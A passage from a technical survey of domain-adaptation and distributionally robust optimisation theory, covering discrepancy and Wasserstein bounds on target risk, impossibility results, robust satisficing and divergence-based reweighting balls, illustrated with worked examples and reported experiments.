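Ben-David and colleagues approximate the discrepancy by training a linear classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better it succeeds, the farther apart the domains are. Finding the best such classifier is intractable in general, and an imperfect one understates the discrepancy, which can make the bound too small. An approximate solution of the transport problem, by contrast, can only overstate $\widehat W$.

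Unlabelled data alone cannot determine $J$. Estimating it requires the error of $h^*$ on labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues observe that a learner with enough labelled target data would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, they assume that $J$ is negligible because words of praise are much the same for books and kitchenware. More distant source domains gave higher errors on the target domain, clothing. However, the bound was too large to be useful for two of the sources, books and DVDs, because the estimated distance alone was well above one half.

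They also analyse training on a mixture of source data and a few labelled target examples. With 1,600 word features and the distance set to 0.715, a value close to those in the experiments, under their theory it is best to ignore the source data once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples, however large the source sample is.

### Losses other than the error rate

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, replace disagreement by an arbitrary loss $\ell$ between two predictions:

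$$\mathrm{disc}_\ell(P_X,Q_X)=\max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(h(X),h'(X))]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h(X),h'(X))]\Big|.$$

Let $h_P^*$ and $h_Q^*$ be the best predictors in the class for source and target. If $\ell$ is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, every $h$ satisfies

$$R(Q,h)-R(Q,h_Q^*)\le\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(h,h_P^*)]+\mathrm{disc}_\ell(P_X,Q_X)+\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(h_P^*,h_Q^*)].$$

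The proof uses the triangle inequality to bound the target loss of $h$ by the sum of three losses, all averaged over the target: the loss between $h$ and $h_P^*$, between $h_P^*$ and $h_Q^*$, and between $h_Q^*$ and the true label. It then averages the first loss over the source instead and adds the discrepancy. (The printed theorem averages the last loss over the source, but the proof needs the target.) Absolute error meets the conditions, but squared error violates the triangle inequality, because the loss between 0 and 2 is 4, while the losses between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2.

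Neither this bound nor the one with $J$ is always smaller. Suppose the class contains a single classifier, with an error rate of 0.2 in both domains. The discrepancy is then zero, so Mansour and colleagues bound its target error by 0.2, the exact value, while the bound with $J$ is $0.2+0.4=0.6$. Now suppose the best source classifier has an error of 0 on the source and 0.5 on the target, and a second classifier has an error of 0.01 on the source and 0 on the target. For the second classifier, the bound with $J$ is 0.02 plus the discrepancy, and the bound of Mansour and colleagues is 0.51 plus the same discrepancy.

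Lee and Raginsky call discrepancy bounds pessimistic because the bounds compare the excess risk on the target with the full risk on the source. This criticism fits the bound with $J$, but Mansour and colleagues compare $h$ with $h_P^*$, so their first term is zero for the best source predictor even if its risk is high. Lee and Raginsky quote a version whose first term is $R(P,h)$, and this version can fail. Suppose the class contains only $h_P^*$ and its opposite, $1-h_P^*$, the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, and the labels agree with $h_P^*$ on 51% of source examples and all target examples. Then $1-h_P^*$ has an excess risk of 1 on the target, but the quoted bound is 0.51.

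Mansour and colleagues derive a training method from the discrepancy, but it reweights the source examples instead of guarding against a worst case. The learner chooses the weights that minimise the discrepancy between the weighted source inputs and the target inputs, then trains on the weighted examples. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) later dropped fixed weights and obtained more favourable bounds in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*.

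### The shifted interval again

The two routes differ in the earlier example, where inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ in the source and on $[0.3,1.3]$ in the target. Let $\mathcal H$ contain the threshold classifiers, which assign label 1 to inputs above $t$. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, so the discrepancy is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any interval. The interval from 1 to 1.3 contains 30% of the target and none of the source, and no interval has a larger difference, so the discrepancy is 0.3 and reweighting cannot reduce it.

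The source threshold is 0.5, and the classifier with that threshold has no source error. If the labelling rule stays fixed, the same classifier has no target error, so $J=0$. If the labels move with the inputs, the target threshold is 0.8. A classifier with threshold $t$ between 0.5 and 0.8 then has error $t-0.5$ on the source and $0.8-t$ on the target, so $J=0.3$.

| | labels move with inputs | labelling rule stays fixed |
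|---|---|---|
| $W_1(P,Q)$ | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| discrepancy | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| best joint error J | 0.3 | 0 |
| bound on target error of "label 1 above 0.5" | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| its actual target error | 0.3 | 0 |

Unlike the Wasserstein distance, the discrepancy bound ranks the fixed rule as the easier case. But a learner with only unlabelled target data cannot use this, because the two cases differ only in $J$.

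When the source and target have identical inputs but flipped labels, the discrepancy is zero and $J=1$. The discrepancy bound is then at least 1, so it is true but uninformative. Theorem 4 has no term for this conflict between labels because the moving-label assumption rules it out.

Theorem 4 does not apply directly to these classifiers either, because 0–1 loss jumps at the threshold and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Lee and Raginsky's Theorem 3 does not require a common Lipschitz constant, but its entropy integral is infinite for this class. Two different thresholds differ by a full unit of loss at the inputs between them, so no finite set of functions approximates the class to within less than one half. A learner could replace the jump with a ramp of width 0.1 and use absolute error, which gives $L=10$. The term $2L\,W_1(P,Q)$ is then 6 even when labels move with the inputs, so the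 bound is uninformative because no loss exceeds 1.

### When the Wasserstein distance controls the discrepancy

The two distances can be compared directly if the predictors are smooth. Suppose every $h\in\mathcal H$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ and $\ell$ changes by at most $\sigma$ per unit of change in either prediction. Then $\ell(h(x),h'(x))$ has Lipschitz constant at most $2\sigma K$ as a function of $x$, and therefore

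$$\mathrm{disc}_\ell(P_X,Q_X)\le2\sigma K\,W_1(P_X,Q_X).$$

The discrepancy can be far smaller than this. If every predictor in the class ignores the brightness of an image, a change in brightness alone leaves the discrepancy at zero, however far it moves the inputs. DRO with a Wasserstein ball does not discount such changes automatically, so the learner must choose a distance that gives brightness little weight.

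Without smoothness, the inequality can fail badly. If all source inputs are at 0.5 and all target inputs are at 0.501, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001. But a threshold fits between the two points, so the discrepancy for threshold classifiers is 1, its largest possible value.

### Transport bounds that keep the joint error

Several papers put the Wasserstein distance into the older bound. Redko, Habrard and Sebban (2016), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport*, prove

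$$R(Q,h)\le R(P,h)+W_1(P_X,Q_X)+J$$

for losses that lie in the unit ball of a kernel's function space, with distances between inputs measured in the same space. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, assume $K$-Lipschitz predictors and absolute error instead, and get $2K\,W_1(P_X,Q_X)$ as the middle term. Both proofs follow the same three steps as before. Neither bound needs the moving-label assumption, because $J$ absorbs whatever the labels do.

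Redko and colleagues estimate $W_1(P_X,Q_X)$ from samples with a margin of order $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. They rely on a concentration theorem that requires $n\ge n_0\,\varepsilon^{-(d'+2)}$ for a margin $\varepsilon$ and some $d'>d$. A margin of order $n^{-1/2}$ violates this condition for large $n$, but their own theorem places the condition on the failure probability $\delta$ instead of on $\varepsilon$. The order $n^{-1/2}$ is still correct for a bounded distance, with a different constant, because McDiarmid's inequality gives a one-sided margin of the same order, as shown in the previous section.

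Shen and colleagues use their bound to train neural networks. One part of the network turns inputs into features, a second estimates the Wasserstein distance between source and target features, and training reduces both this distance and the source error. On twelve adaptation tasks with Amazon reviews, average accuracy rose from 77.8% without adaptation to 82.4%. Matching the covariances of the features instead reached 82.2%, so little of the gain is specific to the Wasserstein distance.

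Aligning the inputs can also make $J$ larger. Redko and colleagues warn that transport may send a positive and a negative source example to the same target point, after which no classifier can separate them. Alignment can increase $J$ even without such collisions. In the shifted-interval example, moving every source input up by 0.3 before training reduces the discrepancy from 0.3 to 0 and gives a classifier with threshold 0.8. If labels move with the inputs, this threshold is correct and $J$ also falls to 0. If the labelling rule is fixed, $J$ and the target error both rise from 0 to 0.3.

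In their paper on joint distributions, Courty and colleagues go further and choose the predictor by solving the transport problem. They pair each target input with the prediction $h(x)$ and minimise, over $h$, the cost of moving the labelled source sample onto this self-labelled target sample. Their bound on target risk is the minimised cost plus a sampling term, the best joint error among suitably smooth predictors, and a penalty for matched pairs whose labels differ too much for their distance. Here the distance term does depend on $h$, so the bound leads to a training method other than ERM. On the shifted interval, the labelling rule stays fixed, but the method cannot detect this and again selects threshold 0.8, because only that threshold gives the predicted labels the same proportions as the source labels.

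### What no algorithm can do without assumptions

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a better algorithm cannot, in general, remove the dependence on both the discrepancy and $J$, even under covariate shift.

The first construction keeps the discrepancy small. It uses 1,000 equally spaced points on the unit interval, with the source uniform on the odd-numbered points and the target uniform on the even-numbered ones. Any interval contains nearly equal shares of both, so the discrepancy for threshold classifiers is 0.002. All source labels are 0. The target labels may be all 0 or all 1, and covariate shift holds either way because no input occurs in both domains. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and the target error rates of any classifier it returns add up to 1, so the classifier is wrong at least half the time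 in one of them. $J$ is 0 when the target labels are all 0 and 1 when they are all 1.

The moving-label assumption excludes the second case, because the optimal map would carry the label 0 along with each source point. Requiring a small Wasserstein distance between the inputs would not exclude it, since that distance is only 0.001 here.

A second construction makes $J$ small and the discrepancy large. Let the source be uniform on $[0,1]$, with label 0 between 0.05 and 0.15 and label 1 elsewhere, and let the target be uniform on $[0,0.05]$. ERM over threshold classifiers picks $t=0.15$, which misclassifies 5% of the source. Reweighting concentrates the weight on source examples below 0.05, so the resulting classifier predicts 1 there.

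| | all target labels are 1 | all target labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| discrepancy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| best joint error J | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| target error of ERM | 1 | 0 |
| target error after reweighting | 0 | 1 |

Reweighting turns complete failure into success in the first case and does the reverse in the second. Without further changes, the second case violates the covariate shift assumption, because source and target give different labels to points below 0.05. The proof avoids this by placing source and target on alternating points in that interval, as in the first construction.

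The theorems concern guarantees that hold for all problems with a small discrepancy or a small $J$. They do not rule out guarantees under stronger assumptions about how the domains are related, and they do not apply if the learner has some target labels. If both quantities are small, plain ERM succeeds without assuming covariate shift.

### Recent refinements

Work since then has mostly changed how the bounds measure the shift. Restricting the maximum to a smaller set of predictors would reduce the discrepancy, but *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) points out that a learner without target labels cannot estimate the resulting local discrepancy. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies training on several domains for use on a new one. It adds an error threshold to the divergence of Ben-David and colleagues, and shows that a single training domain is enough if all domains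 are close under this refined divergence.

Two papers from 2026 compare joint distributions, as the Wasserstein theorem does. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) extends the class-based divergence to inputs and labels together, to capture label shift as well as covariate shift. It can do this because it compares several labelled source domains with one another. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses the chi-square divergence between the joint distributions of source and target. Because the target data has no labels, it fills them in step by step with the model's predictions, so errors in those predictions also distort the estimated divergence.

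*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) tightens a different part of the bound, the sampling term, which shrinks for predictors with high error stability. The bound also contains a term for the distance between source and target domains, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which remains. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still concludes from $J$ that feature alignment, which makes inputs from the two domains look alike, cannot make the target error small if no classifier does well in both.

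## Bounds on target risk that show what a larger radius costs

Lee and Raginsky's domain-adaptation theorem and Zeng and Lam's bound under shift hold only if the ball contains the target distribution, so they give no guarantee when the radius is even slightly too small. Both bounds also loosen as the ball grows beyond that point. Li and colleagues prove a bound that holds at every radius, including zero, so one formula shows both the benefit and the drawback of a larger ball.

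### Four terms

Let $f_P^*$ and $f_Q^*$ be the functions in $F$ with the lowest risk on the source and on the target. The assumptions are those of Lee and Raginsky's Theorem 2. If $\hat f$ minimises the robust risk over a $W_1$ ball of fixed radius $\rho$ around the sample, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every target $Q$ satisfies

$$R(Q,\hat f)-R(Q,f_Q^*)\le L\,D_\rho+\Lambda_\rho+\big(R(P,f_P^*)-R(Q,f_Q^*)\big)+s_n.$$

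$D_\rho$ is the distance left between the target and the ball, measured from $Q$ to the nearest distribution within $\rho$ of $P$. It shrinks as the radius grows and is zero once the ball contains $Q$. The penalty for robustness,

$$\Lambda_\rho=R_\rho(P,f_P^*)-R(P,f_P^*),$$

is the amount by which the worst case in the ball exceeds the ordinary risk of the source's best function. It rises with the radius. The bracket is the gap between the lowest achievable risks on source and target. It does not depend on the training method, and it is negative if the target is the harder problem. The sampling error is

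$$s_n=\frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{72\,L\,\mathrm{diam}}{\sqrt n}+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The proof is short once Lee and Raginsky's uniform convergence over multipliers and functions is available:

$$\begin{aligned}
R(Q,\hat f)&\le R_\rho(P,\hat f)+L\,D_\rho\\
&\le R_\rho(P,f_P^*)+s_n+L\,D_\rho\\
&=R(P,f_P^*)+\Lambda_\rho+s_n+L\,D_\rho.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line compares $Q$ with its nearest neighbour in the ball, where the risk of $\hat f$ is at most the robust risk. The second holds because $\hat f$ minimises the robust risk around the sample. The constant 72 is larger than necessary. Li and colleagues bound the sampling error of the fixed function $f_P^*$ for all multipliers at once, which accounts for 24 of the 72. Lee and Raginsky avoid this contribution by using only the multiplier that is optimal around $P$.

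### What the radius gains over ERM

For $W_1$ the remaining distance is

$$D_\rho=\max\{W_1(P,Q)-\rho,\,0\}.$$

The triangle inequality rules out anything smaller. A mixture with weight $t$ on $Q$ and $1-t$ on $P$ attains this value, because it lies at distance $t\,W_1(P,Q)$ from $P$ and $(1-t)\,W_1(P,Q)$ from $Q$.

The bound for ERM has $L\,W_1(P,Q)$ in place of the first two terms, the same gap, and a smaller sampling error. Sampling error aside, the DRO bound is therefore lower by

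$$L\min\{\rho,\,W_1(P,Q)\}-\Lambda_\rho.$$

The penalty $\Lambda_\rho$ never exceeds $L\rho$, so this gain cannot be negative for radii up to $W_1(P,Q)$. The gain also cannot fall as $\rho$ rises to $W_1(P,Q)$, because $\Lambda_\rho$ is a concave function of $\rho$ that starts at zero with slope at most $L$. Beyond that radius, the benefit stays at $L\,W_1(P,Q)$ while the penalty may keep rising. No radius therefore gives a smaller bound than $\rho = W_1(P,Q)$, the size of the shift.

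Sampling error can cancel the gain. For the ten-parameter class used earlier, with $L=M=\mathrm{diam}=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the sampling error is about $302/\sqrt n$ for DRO and $116/\sqrt n$ for ERM. At a shift of 0.1, the gain is at most 0.1, so ERM has the smaller bound until $n$ exceeds about 3.5 million, even if the source's best function is constant and the penalty is zero.

In the point-mass example from the section on domain adaptation, with losses $|1-\theta z|$ and all source data at $z=1$, there is no gain. The source's best function has $\theta=1$ and slope 1, so moving the data by $\rho$ raises its loss by $\rho$. This penalty equals $L\rho$ because $L=1$, so the two cancel. DRO and ERM also return the same model at every radius below 1, because the robust risk of $\theta$, which is $(1-\theta)+\rho\theta$, is lowest at $\theta=1$.

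### When DRO actually helps

A positive gain requires a source optimum $f_P^*$ that is flatter, at least where the adversary can reach, than the steepest function in $F$. But in that case ERM may do just as well. The first line of the proof holds for any function, so $f_P^*$ itself satisfies

$$R(Q,f_P^*)-R(Q,f_Q^*)\le L\,D_\rho+\Lambda_\rho+\big(R(P,f_P^*)-R(Q,f_Q^*)\big),$$

with no sampling error. If $f_P^*$ is clearly the best function on the source, ERM finds it given enough data. The gain then only measures slack in ERM's bound. DRO keeps a real advantage here if several functions have nearly the same source risk but differ in steepness, because ERM may return a steep one.

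The bound also does not capture the case in which DRO helps most. Let all source data lie at 0 and all target data at 0.1, in the data space $[0,0.2]$, and let $F$ contain $f_1(z)=0.20+4z$ and the constant loss $f_2(z)=0.25$. ERM selects $f_1$, which has risk 0.60 on the target, while DRO selects $f_2$ when the radius exceeds 0.0125. But because $f_1$ is the source optimum, the penalty in the bound is $4\rho$ and the gain is zero.

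The fix is to keep the lowest robust risk in $F$, which is what Lee and Raginsky's theorem bounds, instead of replacing it with the robust risk of $f_P^*$:

$$R(Q,\hat f)-R(Q,f_Q^*)\le L\,D_\rho+\inf_{f\in F}R_\rho(P,f)-R(Q,f_Q^*)+\text{the error in Theorem 2}.$$

The table leaves out sampling error, which is zero here.

| radius ρ | DRO picks | excess risk on Q | bound using the robust risk of $f_P^*$ | bound using the lowest robust risk |
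|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $f_1$ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | $f_2$ | 0 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | $f_2$ | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.2 | $f_2$ | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

As Zeng and Lam's argument suggested, DRO helps here because $F$ contains a much flatter function that is only slightly worse on the source. The radius must be large enough for DRO to select that function. Without any shift, selecting it increases the risk by 0.05.

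### Robust satisficing

Long, Sim and Zhou introduced a related method, robust satisficing, in 2023. It has no ball. The user sets an acceptable loss level $\tau$, and the method looks for a function whose risk rises above that level as slowly as possible when the distribution moves away from the sample. Formally, it finds the smallest $k\ge0$ for which some $f\in F$ satisfies

$$R(Q',f)\le\tau+k\,W_1(Q',P_n)\quad\text{for every distribution }Q'.$$

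This smallest value $k_\tau$ is the model's fragility. For $Q'=P_n$, the condition requires a training loss of at most $\tau$, so Li and colleagues write $\tau$ as the lowest training loss plus a tolerance $\epsilon$. For example, a retailer might accept a cost slightly above the minimum on past data so that its cost rises slowly when demand changes.

The dual function $\phi_{\lambda,f}$ from the proof of Theorem 2 shows how the two methods are related. DRO minimises the sum $\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\phi_{\lambda,f}]$. The satisficing condition is equivalent to $\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\phi_{k,f}]\le\tau$, so satisficing puts a ceiling on the second part of that sum and minimises the multiplier. The same uniform convergence therefore gives a bound on its excess risk on the target:

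$$k_\tau W_1(P,Q)+\epsilon+\big(R(P,f_P^*)-R(Q,f_Q^*)\big)+\frac{48\,C(F)+48\,L\,\mathrm{diam}}{\sqrt n}+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The fragility $k_\tau$ never exceeds $L$. DRO reduces the distance that enters the bound, while satisficing reduces the coefficient on distance from $L$ to $k_\tau$ but adds $\epsilon$ to the bound. Sampling error aside, the satisficing bound is smaller than ERM's if $W_1(P,Q)>\epsilon/(L-k_\tau)$.

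In the point-mass example, satisficing gives $\theta=1-\epsilon$ and has fragility $1-\epsilon$. The table uses the settings that Li and colleagues plot, $\rho=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.6$, with all target data at the point $a$.

| target point a | excess risk, ERM and DRO | DRO bound | excess risk, satisficing | satisficing bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
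| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Satisficing gives up accuracy on the source and does much better at large shifts, but it isn't a more powerful method than DRO. At $\rho=1$ every $\theta$ has the same robust risk, so each satisficing solution is also a DRO solution at that radius. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Wang and coauthors that the two methods share one family of solutions for convex problems. The methods differ in the quantity that the user has to choose.

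### Choosing the radius or the tolerance from partial knowledge

Li and colleagues first compare the methods when the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction. The natural DRO radius is then $W_1(P,Q)$, which makes the remaining distance zero. For satisficing, they set $\tau$ to the worst-case loss of the ERM solution over the ball of that radius around the sample. They also assume that the loss changes at a bounded rate with the model's parameters and that the source risk grows at least quadratically away from its minimum. Under these assumptions, the two penalties agree up to an error of order $n^{-1/4}$. The satisficing bound still contains the term $k_\tau W_1(P,Q)$, so the DRO bound is smaller.

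This advantage comes from the rule for setting $\tau$. A user who knows the size of the shift could instead choose $\tau$ to minimise $\tau+k_\tau W_1(P,Q)$, since the data determine $k_\tau$ for each $\tau$. By the dual formula,

$$\min_\tau\{\tau+k_\tau\rho\}=\min_{f,\,k}\big\{k\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\phi_{k,f}]\big\}=\min_{f\in F}R_\rho(P_n,f).$$

With $\rho=W_1(P,Q)$, satisficing at this $\tau$ returns a solution of the DRO problem, and the advantage disappears.

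If the user knows the direction but not the size, the target is some member of a known family of distributions that move away from $P$. The user guesses one member $P_t$. DRO takes the radius $W_1(P,P_t)$, and satisficing takes as $\tau$ the loss of the ERM solution on $P_t$. Satisficing then has the smaller penalty, up to sampling error, because DRO guards against the worst distribution in the ball and not just against $P_t$. The shift term of satisficing is also smaller if the guess is low enough, namely if

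$$\frac{W_1(P,P_t)}{W_1(P,Q)}\le1-\frac{k_\tau}{L}.$$

With a fragility of $0.6L$, the guessed distance must be at most 40% of the true one. If the guess is at least the true distance, DRO's bound has no shift term but a larger penalty, so either bound may be smaller. However, if the known direction is also the worst one for $f_P^*$, the penalties agree up to sampling error, and DRO has the smaller bound for every such guess.

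### Newsvendor and lot-sizing experiments

In the first experiment, a newsvendor orders two products before knowing demand. Source demand is normal with mean 50, standard deviation 2 and correlation 0.3. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. The total order may not exceed 105 units.

With an ordinary $W_1$ ball, DRO returns the ERM solution to this problem, as in the earlier example with equally steep losses. The loss has the same Lipschitz constant for every order, $\sqrt{3^2+5^2}\approx5.8$, and reaches that slope when demand is large. Li and colleagues restrict the ball to normal distributions with the source's covariance, so the adversary can move only the mean. Their theorem does not cover this restricted ball, because the proof uses duality over all distributions.

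When the shift size was known, they drew 500 random shift directions for each size. DRO had lower target loss than satisficing overall, and satisficing was mostly worse than ERM. DRO beat ERM in only some directions. It protects the second product, whose shortages cost more, so it does well if demand for that product rises. The direction is especially important because of the capacity limit. Given the exact source mean, ERM would order about 51.3 and 51.9 items, a total only 1.7 below the limit, so robust methods can add almost no stock and mostly have to move it from one product to the other.

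With a known direction, the true shift was 16, and the guesses ranged from a third to four times that size. Li and colleagues sampled 50 directions in which demand rose mainly for the second product and 50 in which it rose mainly for the first. When demand rose mainly for the second product, both methods could improve on ERM at low guesses, satisficing sometimes more than DRO, but DRO did better than satisficing at high guesses. When demand rose mainly for the first product, satisficing deteriorated quickly as the guess increased, while DRO stayed close to ERM at low guesses and became worse at high ones.

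In the second experiment, on network lot-sizing, ten stores stock up in advance and can later move goods between stores or place emergency orders, which cost 30 per item. Each store holds at most 40 items. Source demand per store has mean 20 and variance 50. The target mean is shifted upwards by a vector of length 4, which is about 1.3 items per store if spread evenly, compared with a standard deviation of about 7. Li and colleagues evaluated each stocking plan on 1,000 target demands.

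When the guessed shift was too small, both robust methods generally had lower average costs than ERM, and satisficing did best when the guess was far too small. When the guess was high, the results depended on the price of initial stock. If an item cost 5 in advance, DRO quickly ordered so much that later costs were close to zero, and its total cost was well above the other two methods'. If an item cost 20, DRO ordered more cautiously and could beat satisficing. Repeating the experiment with a true shift of 3 gave broadly the same pattern.

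### Centring the ball on a fitted distribution

The newsvendor ball contains only normal distributions. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022), in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, use a parametric family only for the centre. They fit the family to the sample and guard against every distribution within $\rho$ of the fitted one, $\hat P$. For $W_1$, the three-term coverage argument works as before. If

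$$\rho\ge W_1(P,Q)+W_1(P,\hat P),$$

the excess risk on $Q$ is at most $2L_Q^*\rho$, where $L_Q^*$ is again the Lipschitz constant of $f_Q^*$.

Here $W_1(P,\hat P)$ takes the place of the distance between source and sample in Zeng and Lam's bound. For a normal family with known covariance and a fitted mean, $W_1(P,\hat P)$ is at most the distance from $P$ to the normal distribution with the same mean, plus a sampling error of order $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of each coordinate. The sampling error avoids the slow $n^{-1/d}$ rate, but if $P$ is not normal, its distance from the normal family remains at any sample size. The method therefore suits small samples and families that fit well.

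Dimension still affects how much computation is needed. The robust risk around $\hat P$ averages over a continuous distribution, which Iyengar and colleagues approximate with $m$ artificial examples drawn from it. One of their theorems requires $m$ of order $(2/\rho)^d$, which is $10^{10}$ for $\rho=0.2$ and $d=10$. Another requires only order $\rho^{-6}$ times the complexity of $F$. In most of their experiments, they used 50 artificial examples for each real one.

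They tested the approach on stock returns, whose distribution changes over time and doesn't belong to any simple family. The loss is the average squared shortfall below a target return.

| centre of the ball | 30 industries: ERM | 30 industries: DRO | 6 portfolios: ERM | 6 portfolios: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sample | 210.1 | 195.1 | 28.9 | 28.0 |
| fitted normal | 84.6 | 62.1 | 28.8 | 27.9 |
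| fitted beta | 35.3 | 34.3 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

For the 30 industries, most of the improvement comes from fitting a distribution, and less comes from the ball. For the six portfolios, the beta family fits worse than the sample itself, and DRO barely corrects for this.

In another test, Iyengar and colleagues predicted earnings for people under 25 from data on older people. Both DRO methods clearly beat ERM, but DRO around the fitted centre did little better than DRO around the sample. They chose the radius using a small labelled sample from the target, which many users would not have.

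### Is the bound the first of its kind?

Li and colleagues describe their result as the first target bound that makes the trade-off in the DRO radius explicit. Read narrowly, the claim is plausible, because the earlier target bounds by Lee and Raginsky, Zeng and Lam, and Iyengar and colleagues need a ball that reaches the target, and none contains a term that falls as the radius grows. However, Li and colleagues also describe existing DRO theory as covering only source performance or the worst case over a ball, which all three earlier results contradict. They cite neither Zeng and Lam nor Iyengar and colleagues.

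The mathematical step is also small. For a target inside the ball, Lee and Raginsky's Theorem 2 already implies a bound of the same form. Its sampling error in the ten-parameter example is $280/\sqrt n$, compared with $302/\sqrt n$ for the new bound. For a target outside the ball, the extra term follows from the Lipschitz condition. For satisficing, three of the four authors had already published a target bound in 2024. The new bound improves the high-dimensional rate from order $n^{-1/d}$ to $n^{-1/2}$ and shows the effect of the tolerance.

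### Moving the centre towards known averages

A user may know some averages of the target distribution, such as the mean age of a clinic's patients. In *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021) use these averages to move the centre of the ball before optimising for the worst case within it. The new centre is the distribution with the known averages that has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the source, $\mathrm{KL}(P'\,\|\,P)$. When the source is represented by a sample, this reweights the training points.

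For example, suppose a sample contains equal numbers of patients aged 30, 50 and 70, and the target's mean age is 60. The new weights are proportional to $e^{c\cdot\text{age}}$, with $c$ chosen to give the right mean, so the three ages get weights 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. DRO then minimises the worst-case risk over all distributions $Q'$ that have the known averages and satisfy $\mathrm{KL}(P_n'\,\|\,Q')\le r$, where $P_n'$ is the reweighted sample. Because $P_n'$ comes first in this divergence, $Q'$ may put mass on points outside the sample. The more common order, $\mathrm{KL}(Q'\,\|\,P_n')$, forbids this.

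The minimised worst-case loss is a certificate for the risk on $P'$. If the data can take only $m$ different values, Sutter and colleagues show that the risk exceeds this certificate with probability at most $(n+1)^m e^{-rn}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $r$ is the radius. With ten values and 1,000 examples, a radius of 0.072 lowers this bound to about 5%. They also prove that, as $n$ grows, no other method based on the reweighted sample gives a smaller certificate with the same rate of failure.

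But the certificate is for $P'$, so it covers the actual target only if the two coincide. A target with a quarter of its patients aged 30 and the rest aged 70 also has mean age 60. If a model errs on every 30-year-old and on nobody else, its error rate is 12% under $P'$ and 25% on this target. Sutter and colleagues prove that any target with a density relative to $P$ is the closest distribution for some choice of known average. But that average is the mean of $\log(dQ/dP)$, so the user would already have to know the density ratio. This is possible in off-policy evaluation, where the user predicts the loss of a new decision rule from data collected under an old one and knows how often each rule takes each action in each state.

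Sutter and colleagues tested the method on real data from 303 patients with and without heart disease. They trained on 20 patients from the oldest fifth of the men and gave the learner the averages of the features and the label over all 303 patients, accurate to within 0.001. At some radii, the resulting classifier was about as accurate as logistic regression trained on the full data set. They reported the accuracy at each radius they tried, so the experiment does not show that a user could have found a good radius in advance. Reweighting can only match averages that lie within the range of the sample. All 20 training patients were men, so no weights could have reproduced the share of women in the full data set.

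## Balls defined by reweighting the data

Sutter and colleagues reweight the sample to match averages that the user knows. With a ball defined by an f-divergence, the user does not need to know any averages, because DRO guards against every reweighting up to a certain size. This suits a shift in the mix of subpopulations, such as when a clinic sees the same kinds of patients as before but in different proportions. Reweighting cannot produce a target distribution that has mass where the source has none.

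Most of the theory uses the Cressie–Read family of divergences, which has one parameter $k>1$:

$$\varphi_k(s)=\frac{s^k-ks+k-1}{k(k-1)}.$$

The density ratio $r=dQ/dP$ has mean 1 under $P$, so the ball of radius $\rho$ contains exactly those $Q$ with $\mathbb{E}_P[r^k]\le1+k(k-1)\rho$. Order $k=2$ gives $\frac12\mathbb{E}_P[(r-1)^2]$, which is half the chi-square divergence defined earlier. All chi-square radii below include this factor of ½. As $k$ approaches 1, the divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

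### A classifier with 5% error

Suppose a classifier has error rate $p=0.05$ on the source, and take a chi-square ball with $\rho=0.5$. The adversary raises the error rate by putting more weight on the examples that the classifier gets wrong. Averaging the weights over all the errors, and separately over all the correct examples, leaves the new error rate $q$ unchanged and cannot increase the divergence, by Jensen's inequality. The adversary therefore needs only two weights, $q/p$ on errors and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ on correct examples. Their divergence is $(q-p)^2/(2p(1-p))$, and setting it equal to $\rho$ gives

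$$q=p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}=0.05+\sqrt{0.0475}\approx0.268.$$

The weights are 5.36 on the misclassified examples and 0.771 on the rest. Both are positive, their mean is $0.05\times5.36+0.95\times0.771=1$, and their divergence is $\frac12(0.05\times4.36^2+0.95\times0.229^2)=0.5$, so this reweighting is valid. A classifier that is 95% accurate on the source can therefore be wrong on about 27% of a target in the ball.

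Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, derive this formula for $p$ below $1/(1+2\rho)$, which is one half here. When $p$ is at or above that value, the adversary can take all the weight off the correct examples, so the worst-case error is 1.

The worst-case error depends on the classifier only through $p$, and it never falls as $p$ rises. A classifier with the fewest errors on the sample therefore also has the lowest worst-case error. So for 0–1 loss, every ERM solution also solves the DRO problem, and adding the ball changes only the guarantee.

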